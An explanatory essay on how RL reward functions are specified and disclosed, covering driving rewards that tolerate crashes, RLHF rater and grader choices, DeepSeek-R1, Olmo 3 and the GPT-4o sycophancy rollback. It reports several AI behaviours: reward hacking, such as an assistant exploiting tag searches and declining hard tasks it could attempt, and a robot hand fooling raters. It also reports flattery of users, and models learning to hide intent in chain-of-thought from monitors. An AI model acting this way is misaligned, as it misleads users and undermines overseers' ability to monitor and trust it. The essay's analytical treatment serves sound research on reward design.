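Two of the rewards correctly rank parking above a crash, but they may still accept too much risk. To find out how much, a reader can compare parking with a gamble in which the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the p at which the gamble and parking have the same expected return:

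G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

For each crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the crash itself happens after half a trip. The distance per crash at the indifference point is therefore

km per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

Suppose a designer gives 100 for a successful drive, −50 for one that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 for staying parked. Driving and parking have equal expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 50/150, or 1/3. On a 10 km route, that means an average of one crash every (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km. A car that crashes on just under two-thirds of its trips would rank above a parked one.

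Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates allowed by the nine driving rewards with an estimated rate for drunk teenagers. They calculated that rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, a published estimate of the increase in risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. All nine rewards allowed more frequent crashes than this. The strictest, from the crowd-driving paper, allowed a crash about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate for drunk teenagers. The human figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 to change the conclusion.

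The teenagers crash about once every 2,000 km. On the invented 10 km route, with 100 for arriving and 0 for parking, the return for a crash would have to be about −19,950 instead of −50 for driving to be better than parking only below that crash rate, which few people would guess from the formula.

Indifference points also depend on details outside the reward function, such as the time limit. The junction paper penalises each 0.2-second step by 0.01, and a parked car accumulates this penalty until time runs out. With the 20-second limit that Knox and colleagues used, p is 0.835, so driving scores at least as well as parking if it crashes on no more than 16.5% of attempts. The junction paper also uses a 60-second limit when the driver's view is blocked. If nothing else changes, parking then returns −3 instead of −1, which raises the maximum crash rate to 35% even though the driver can see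 less.

Knox and colleagues published their assumptions, so readers can check their work too. Their appendix gives the return for a crash in the crowd-driving task as −515.71, which does not produce their reported p of 0.9617. The −515.71 figure leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Including that part gives −2,341.9, the figure in the table above, which produces the reported p.

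One defence of small crash penalties is that a beginner crashes often, so a penalty of 20,000 per crash may lead the learner to conclude that the safest policy is never to move, and to stop improving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. A paper that uses a temporary penalty could state both the true reward and the temporary one.

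### The one complete paper

Liang and colleagues' 2018 paper on a system called CIRL is the only one with a complete specification, and its reward is one of the seven that give a crash a higher return than staying parked. In the table, it is the town-driving reward with returns of 36,000, 16,900 and 0. Both papers that passed the preference check left out their discount factor. These three papers do not support Knox and colleagues' conjecture that papers with missing details tend to have worse rewards, but they are far too few to refute it.

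CIRL disclosed everything needed to find the flaw, yet Knox and colleagues identified it about three years after publication. Readers of the other papers would have needed to write to the authors first. One team reported a flaw in its own paper, noting that the racing car always tried to stay in the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues found the wrong rankings and the tolerance for crashes only after publication. Their review therefore shows that outsiders can find such errors, but not that disclosure leads anyone to look for them in time.

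Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) later found more problems by reading formulas. Their *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* lists 12 driving papers with a fixed penalty for any collision, so a gentle bump is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Many papers reward speed or distance travelled as a stand-in for progress, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Nine papers leave out passenger comfort.

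A flaw is harder to find by reading when the formula looks reasonable and the reader has to think of an unusual comparison to see the problem. Suppose a designer rewards a taxi for the fraction of the route it completes. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi that always stops halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

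A reward function is easier to interpret when its return has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the number of steps taken. If it is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Knox advises designers to aim for this clarity. The return from a weighted sum of speed, steering angle and distance from the kerb has no such meaning, so a reader has to work out example returns to see which behaviour it favours.

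### A simple reward for treating sepsis

The reward of the AI Clinician is much easier to read. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the system in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records how to dose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no rewards in between and a discount factor of 0.99.

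A reward based on survival measures the outcome that matters most and avoids the problems of shaping. But readers can see from the formula that it penalizes a risky treatment decision only if the decision changes the recorded chance of survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included some of the AI Clinician's creators, defined four kinds of hazardous treatment decision and counted how often each occurred. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than human doctors had made in three of the categories, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage these hazards and retrained the system, which became safer without a measured loss in performance.

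In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned that an algorithm can draw the wrong conclusions from hospital records if they omit something that influenced the doctors' decisions. For example, doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, who die more often. If the records do not fully capture how sick each patient was, the drugs will look more harmful than they are. Readers could not find this problem in the reward function, because it comes from the data and would occur even with a perfectly chosen reward.

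### Trial-and-error design

The reward function in a paper is often the last of several versions. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*), 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

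A reward tuned in this way may work well only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting and tested for it in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

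The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and scored each reward by how long its agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates. A reward's success under one setting therefore barely predicted its success under another.

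The choice of algorithm mattered too. With one reward, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm scored 232,055 on average, while agents trained with A2C scored 107. Comparisons between algorithms are unreliable if the researchers tuned the reward using only one of them, and a reader who sees only the final reward cannot tell whether they did.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with RL training, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task when food and water were farthest apart.

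Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed at that moment. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the values look sensible. The walk to the food can take nine steps, by which time the agent has a 61% chance of being thirsty again, so it does better by collecting 0.3 over and over. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

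The study used one artificial task, and an hour is much less than a real project would take. The participants' failures are still informative because the task was simple. The algorithms could learn it without shaping, yet 97% of participants shaped their reward.

Trial-and-error reward design resembles outcome switching in clinical trials, which the COMPare team detected by comparing trial reports with earlier plans. In both cases, researchers see results, change what they are measuring or rewarding, and often publish only the final version. But unlike switching an outcome, which doesn't change the patients' health, revising a reward and retraining produces a different policy that may actually be better, so it is more like adjusting a drug's dose during development.

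Revising a reward is more like picking a favourable outcome in a clinical trial when researchers also use the reward to judge success, because they can change it until their own method wins. If they instead fix a separate measure in advance, such as collisions per kilometre, they can revise the reward freely without changing how they judge success. Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of revision: tuning a separately stated shaping reward, and changing the main reward because the designers have learned something about which outcomes matter. A reader would need the reward's revision history to know which kind took place.

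### Tools that compare or test rewards

Checking rewards by hand takes time and imagination. Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and considered it impractical to search by hand for every kind of unintended incentive. Several newer tools automate part of the work and can evaluate a reward without training a policy on it.

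Some methods measure the distance between two reward functions. Subtracting one function from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing how policies rank. Flipping the sign of every reward reverses the ranking, yet barely changes the numbers if the rewards are tiny. EPIC (2020) therefore removes the effects of shaping that doesn't alter the ranking and rescales both functions to a standard size before comparing them. DARD (2022) also accounts for how the environment responds to actions.

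Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) went further in *STARC*, removing every difference between rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. They proved that a small STARC distance limits how much a designer can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, and that a large distance means a substantial loss is possible. EPIC offers neither guarantee under their definition of loss. In their experiments, STARC also tracked the worst possible loss more closely than EPIC or DARD. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, though researchers can still compute the distance in continuous environments.

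*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, for rewards with opposite signs. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 does not mean that two rewards are half alike.

These tools can show that a reward is wrong only if someone has the right one to compare it with, and for driving nobody does. They could be more useful for comparing the reward in a paper with the one in its code, or one version with the next. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the whole reward, the STARC distance between the intended reward and the coded one would be 1. Calculating the distance also requires the discount factor and a model of the environment, so a paper that prints only its reward function does not give readers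 enough information to do it.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward function with a person's judgments instead of with a correct reward. The person picks the better trajectory in each of several pairs, and the coefficient measures how often the reward function ranks the pair the same way. Without ties, the score is the number of matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs. A reward function that matches the person's choice on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners who had to choose between finished reward functions. Access to it raised their rate of choosing rewards that produced good policies by 41%.

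In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All saw 15 pairs of landings with the expert's preferences and the returns under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when the practitioner had not. The difference was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Even with the coefficient, practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average.

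The coefficient can reveal a flaw only if the pairs include it. If every pair in a driving test showed two successful trips, the CARLA reward could score well, and nobody would learn that it ranks a crash above a parked car. According to Muslimani and colleagues, most tools that use a language model to help write rewards require training an agent on each candidate reward, which was too slow for an interactive study.

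*HERALD* (2026) uses a method from software testing to examine rewards for language models that search for information and answer with citations. Before any training, it tests whether the reward prefers an output that breaks one of the task's rules, then looks for the smallest added check that reverses the preference. It found the same failure with outputs from four models, and a stricter reward with more checks could still be exploited.

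There is still little evidence that such repairs improve trained models. In the *HERALD* training experiment, the added check applied to only 18 of 58,368 trajectories, too few to show that the repair made violations less common.

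## What must be disclosed when the reward is learned or graded

The CARLA driving reward fits on one line, so a reader can calculate that it ranks crashing above staying parked. A language model's reward is rarely that short, because it depends on whom the developers hired to judge outputs, what they asked those people to look for, which software they used as a grader and how they combined the results. Readers need to see these choices to know what training favoured.

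### Raters and what they compare

When a reward is learned through RLHF, a reader needs to know how developers selected the raters, who the raters were and how often they agreed with one another. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI selected raters whose judgments agreed with those of its researchers. Roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of its raters were white. Selecting for agreement gives cleaner data, but it also moves the reward towards the researchers' own opinions. Researchers have found ChatGPT models to be more politically biased after RLHF, although the exact cause is unclear.

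The developers then write instructions for the raters. If they ask raters to reject any answer that breaks a rule, an evasive answer becomes the safe choice, and the reward model learns to favour evasion. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions affects the trained model. Readers need the full text of the instructions, because a summary such as "helpful and harmless" doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

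The information raters see matters as much as the question they are asked. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked the same on screen. A reader who knew that raters had only one flat view could have predicted this. In another study, which used text rather than images, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

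Finally, the developers choose which outputs to compare. If no pair contains both a flattering answer and a blunt, correct one, the reward model's scores for flattery have no direct basis in the comparisons. Readers therefore need the full set of comparisons, or at least a random sample and an account of where the prompts came from.

### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a gap between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B to the same prompt, then

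P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

over all the comparisons. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

This loss function assumes that everyone shares one scale and that disagreement is noise. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of short answers. RL then raises the reward by giving everybody short answers, so a preference held by 60% of raters can determine nearly 100% of the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues warn that reward models can suppress minority preferences in this way. Developers could instead fit a model that allows for several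 groups, so a reader needs to know which loss function they used and how they handled ties and disagreements.

### Adding signals together

Developers usually combine several rewards, and the weights can determine which behaviour earns the most reward overall. In an invented example, a developer scores answers from 0 to 1 for quality and for predicted thumbs-up votes. An honest answer gets 0.7 for quality and 0.4 for votes, and a flattering one gets 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for votes.

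| Weight on votes | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 | Honest |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 | Honest |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.66 | Flattering |

The ranking switches at a weight of about 29%. A reader who knows only that the developer "also considers user feedback" can't tell whether the weight used is above or below that point. The range of each signal matters too, because a signal with a wider range has more influence at the same weight.

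*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its first reasoning models, reports that part of the training used the sum of an accuracy reward and a language reward. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The language reward was the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. A correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language therefore scored the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language. Such extreme cases were probably rare in training, but readers can find the tie and ask about it because the paper published the formula.

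### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is most reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. Developers therefore often penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. With prompt x, answer y, policy π and starting model π₀, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their original values. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. Under this objective, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

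Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives 2 to a flattering answer and 1 to an honest one. With this reward model, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty flatters 23% of the time when the penalty coefficient β is 1 and 94% of the time when β is 0.2.

Even reporting β is not enough if the developers replace the reference model π₀ during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. In the example with β = 1, if training converged before each replacement, flattery would rise from 23% in the first round to 45% in the second and 94% in the fifth. Five rounds at β = 1 would give the same result as one round at β = 0.2. So readers need the coefficient, the reference model and the schedule for replacing it.

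They also need to know where the penalty enters the calculation. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that PPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. The penalties accumulate, which may discourage long answers even though nobody chose to reward brevity. DeepSeek used GRPO, which puts the penalty in the training loss instead.

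### When to stop

Longer training gives the policy more chances to find flaws in the reward, so the stopping point affects the policy's final behaviour. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the last RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could add these rewards safely only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

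Other developers stop training for less principled reasons. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers released the largest reasoning version after 750 RL steps, then continued to 2,300 and stopped because they had run out of computing power, while performance was still improving. Knowing this is useful because a team that reuses the recipe with a larger budget will train past the point anyone has tested.

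Developers also save many versions of a model during training and pick one. In the stages before RL, the Olmo team chose partly by what they call "vibe tests", in which they asked each candidate questions and judged the replies by feel. Whatever guides this choice acts as an unwritten part of the objective, so developers should disclose it.

### Tests, rubrics and AI graders

For some tasks, developers can replace human raters with an automated check, such as a program that compares an answer with a key. Emma Jordan, an RL researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that people's reading preferences are an imperfect basis for rewards because they are subjective. An automated check avoids that problem but introduces others.

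*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a blog post, gives a small example. The model must extract facts from press releases about military operations in Afghanistan, and its reward is the fraction of fields that match the answer key. In 197 of 4,822 items, the key spells the province of Paktia as "paktya". On those items, a model that uses the usual spelling and gets the other four fields right scores 0.8 instead of 1. The scoring code has no error, so readers could find this flaw only by looking at the answer key.

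The code does show a second flaw. A blank field and an invented value both receive zero reward, so guessing never lowers the reward. If a false value would do more harm than a missing one, the designer has to penalise it explicitly.

The same post describes how an assistant that Shopify built for shop owners exploited flaws in its reward. When a user wanted a list of customers with enabled accounts, the model searched for customers whose tags contained "enabled" instead of using the account status field. On hard tasks, it also learned to explain why it could not help instead of attempting them. A reader would be more likely to notice such loopholes in a sample of high-scoring outputs than in the checking code.

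DeepSeek's published details show how much a description of a grader can tell a reader. The *Nature* supplement gives these for several types of problem:

- In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.
- Science questions have four to eight options, and the reward depends only on the option chosen. A random guess therefore earns full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.
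- For some of the programming problems, DeepSeek used an older model to write test cases. It threw out tests that failed correct programs and kept those that caught incorrect ones. The tests are thus good at catching mistakes that earlier programmers had made, but may miss new ones.

The training algorithm can reinforce a loophole more strongly when it is rarely found. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer gets a value of 1. If only one passes, it gets about 3.9. If that one answer passed because of a faulty test, training reinforces it almost four times as strongly as it would each passing answer in the first case.

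When no program can check an answer, developers may have an AI model grade it against a rubric, a set of written criteria. DeepSeek published the full prompt it used to have its V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 had to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two candidates, and judge whether they were helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative. The prompt has no instruction about flattery. It also uses the wording of the judge prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which DeepSeek reported a score of 92.3%. That score is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the training reward came from almost the same test. Readers could not have spotted this overlap if DeepSeek had written only that it "used an AI judge".

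V3's weights also determine what counts as "helpful", so a reader needs the prompt, the exact model version, and examples of the model's verdicts.

### Why publishing the weights is not enough

If a developer published the reward model, others could run it, which is valuable, but they couldn't read its criteria from its weights. There are millions or billions of weights, and no single one represents politeness or length. To find out whether the model favours long answers, researchers have to give it long and short answers and compare the scores, and they will find only the biases they think to test for.

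Test results can partly replace a readable formula. The simplest are scores on a fixed set of pairs of answers chosen to represent known problems. Overall accuracy is less useful, because a reward model could agree with people on 95% of the pairs in an ordinary test set and still get every pair about flattery wrong, if those pairs make up less than 5% of the set. The developer should publish both answers in each pair and the difference in reward between them.

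Sensitivity tests change one feature and keep the rest the same. To test for length, researchers can pad an answer with empty sentences and measure how much its reward rises. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that people will prefer the padded answer to the original. To test for flattery, researchers can put a false belief in the user's question and compare the rewards for an answer that corrects it and one that agrees with it.

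DeepSeek tested one of its own reward terms this way by training a smaller model with and without the language reward. The model increasingly mixed languages without the reward but kept to one language with it, while doing about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

The remaining danger is over-optimisation, in which further training raises the score from the reward model while making the outputs worse. To detect it, developers need a second measure that training does not use. A graph in the *Nature* supplement shows the reward from DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model rising over about 700 steps while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the reward model scored helpfulness, not programming. The policy may have become more helpful while losing some coding skill. New human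 ratings of outputs from the same steps would help distinguish that from over-optimisation.

The supplement also shows that DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no limit on the length of the texts the model scored during RL, so scores for longer texts were extrapolations. This may have mattered little, because DeepSeek judged helpfulness only on the final summary of each response, not on the long reasoning before it.

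### The 2023 disclosure list

Casper and colleagues drew up a list of 11 things that developers should disclose about RLHF, to the public or to auditors.

| Area | Items |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | Pretraining and its data; how the developer selected and trained raters; how it chose examples; the type of feedback; quality control and agreement between raters |
| Reward model | The loss function and the treatment of disagreement; test results, including attempts to make the reward model fail |
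| Policy | Test results, including attempts to make the model misbehave and checks for risky abilities |
| Wider safety | Internal and external audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correction |

The list is strongest on the people and the data, where secrecy hides the most arbitrary choices. Casper and colleagues also address the fear that disclosure would help others build dangerous systems. They argue that developers can often describe safety measures without revealing how to copy the model, and can show auditors the rest in private.

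But the list has no items for the weights that combine several rewards, the drift penalty or the stopping rule. A company could comply fully without disclosing whether user votes made up 5% or 50% of the reward. Gilbert and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues cite, propose a log of reward components that would help fill this gap. Most items also call for descriptions and reports, so a developer could summarise its rater instructions instead of publishing them.

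### DeepSeek-R1 and fully open models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that named the types of reward but gave few details. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to referees, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The table compares the two versions with Olmo 3.

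| Part of the specification | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, after peer review | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL prompts | General types | Numbers for each type, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 66,000 on helpfulness | About 100,000 published prompts |
| Comparisons | A reference to the method used for an earlier model | 66,000 pairs judged by AI, with the judge's prompt | 200,000 published pairs |
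| Drift penalty | Formula without the value of β | Formula, a β of 0.001 and the replacement schedule | None, as the team states in its paper |
| Length of RL | "Until convergence" for the reasoning stage | 1,700 steps for the last stage, with preference rewards in the final 400 | 750 steps, later 2,300, with training logs |

It isn't clear how many of these additions the referees requested, but they had some power over publication, which most readers of model cards lack. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that it is very hard to evaluate a system's risks unless developers share much of this process. DeepSeek still did not publish its training data with the paper. The review also came late for catching errors, since people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by the day the reviewed paper appeared.

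Fully open projects disclose much more. *Tulu 3* (2024) came with its training recipes, code, evaluation tools and data, including the datasets for a stage of RL with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code, logs and intermediate model versions for every stage of Olmo 3's training.

This openness lets a reader find out what a vague term means in practice. For the "preference tuning" of the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the team took the preferred answer in each pair from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. No person or AI judge compared the two answers, although the term suggests that people expressed preferences. The method trains the Olmo model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It rewards the Olmo model for differing from the small model in the ways the large one does, which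 could include habits of style as well as better reasoning. The team had a good practical reason for using this method, because training their model to imitate more of the large model's answers made it worse.

Open access to a model's earlier training data also helps readers avoid crediting a reward with gains it did not cause. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which training with a meaningless reward raised test scores as much as the correct reward did, because the starting model had already seen the test questions. They therefore removed overlapping questions from the data for their own RL experiments.

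The open projects show that complete disclosure is feasible, at least for an institute that doesn't depend on selling the model. It is less clear that anyone reads all of the disclosed material, because outsiders have no obligation to check 200,000 pairs and the full training code.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained how the reward had changed, so this is a rare case where we can examine what effect disclosure might have had.

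OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o on Thursday and Friday, 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

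In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one that followed on 2 May.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), disclosed that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The same thing happens in the invented example above, where giving votes more weight puts the flattering answer first. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the reward weights nor an experiment that removed only the votes, so outsiders can't confirm it.

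OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured flattery.
- In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. These trials counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among other measures. A model trained to win votes will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so this was not an independent check.
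- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report flattery.

OpenAI launched the update because the users in the trials had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Advance disclosure might not have prevented it. OpenAI's staff already knew about the new reward, had discussed the risk of flattery and had heard the testers' doubts. But they had no test for flattery and no rule that allowed doubts about behaviour to stop a launch. OpenAI later promised both, among other changes.

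Outsiders knew enough to ask about flattery. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that models trained on people's approval can learn to pander to them, and that data taken freely from product users can be biased. The BlenderBot 3 report had raised similar doubts about thumbs-up votes. If OpenAI had announced two weeks before the launch that it was adding votes to the reward, and had disclosed their weight and the tests it had run for known side effects, a critic could have asked for the results on flattery. OpenAI would have had none. It is uncertain whether it would then have delayed the launch, since it overruled its own testers.

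Disclosure would probably have sped up the diagnosis. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes contained too little information. Users noticed the behaviour within days but learned about the new reward, which was based on votes, only on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. If a dated change log had listed the reward, they could have suspected the votes at once. Other companies training on similar votes could also have checked their own models sooner.

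### Behaviour documents

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, already discouraged flattery. OpenAI publishes it to show people more clearly what it aims for in training and evaluation. The company also uses it internally, as the expert testers judge new models partly by whether they fit the values in it.

A published description of intended behaviour gives outsiders something close to a prespecified outcome. When ChatGPT became more flattering, users could point to the Model Spec to show that this broke OpenAI's own rules. Otherwise, OpenAI could have called the change a matter of taste. The transparency index found that companies are far more open about intended behaviour than about training, so such a description is often the best standard readers have.

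But a behaviour document differs from the training objective. OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec. The document therefore informs only part of the reward, and its influence depends on how the signals are weighted. The Model Spec discouraged flattery throughout April 2025, but the reward shifted towards flattery. Even if a developer rewarded only compliance with the document, the reward would depend on how a grader interpreted each rule.

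Testing is needed to show how closely models follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledged after the episode that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations. It had extensive tests for some parts of the Model Spec, such as which instructions take priority and what content to refuse, but was still working on areas those tests did not cover. Readers of the Model Spec could not tell which rules had been tested. If OpenAI had published a test result beside each rule, the rule against flattery would have had no result before the launch.

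## Failures that a published specification would not show

The flaw in the CARLA reward is in the formula, so a reader can find it by calculation. Training can also go wrong when the written specification is sound. The code may not implement the specification, the environment may reward behaviour that nobody intended, or the model may learn a different goal that only happened to match the rewarded one.

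### Code that differs from the intention

In 2019, OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a text in a positive tone. The objective was the usual one, a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, and the net effect was a model that sought the worst ratings while still writing natural language:

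Intended: maximise E[r] − β·KL

In effect: maximise −E[r] − β·KL

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward during training. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. A specification of the intended reward would not have shown this bug, because the error was in the code.

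A single sign error can greatly change a model's behavior. Suppose the starting model writes explicit text once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is −3 for explicit text and 1 for anything else, and β is 0.4. The best policy writes explicit text about once in 22 million attempts under the intended objective, but 96% of the time if the reward's sign is reversed.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests letting any rater halt training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line. Publishing the objective beforehand would not have helped, because the objective was fine. It would have helped to test the finished code by giving it one clearly good text and one clearly bad one and checking which scored higher.

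Anthropic's error was harder to notice because the model's answers stayed normal. Current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to catch cheating. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often stated in their reasoning that they meant to subvert a task. It also found that if training directly penalises what models write there, they can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. Anthropic therefore tries not to base rewards on the reasoning. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued this practice (Anthropic, 2025).

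Two exceptions came to light in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had let reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came mostly late in training, and all involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that an error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. The affected episodes were in operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's account doesn't give the dates when the error began or was found.

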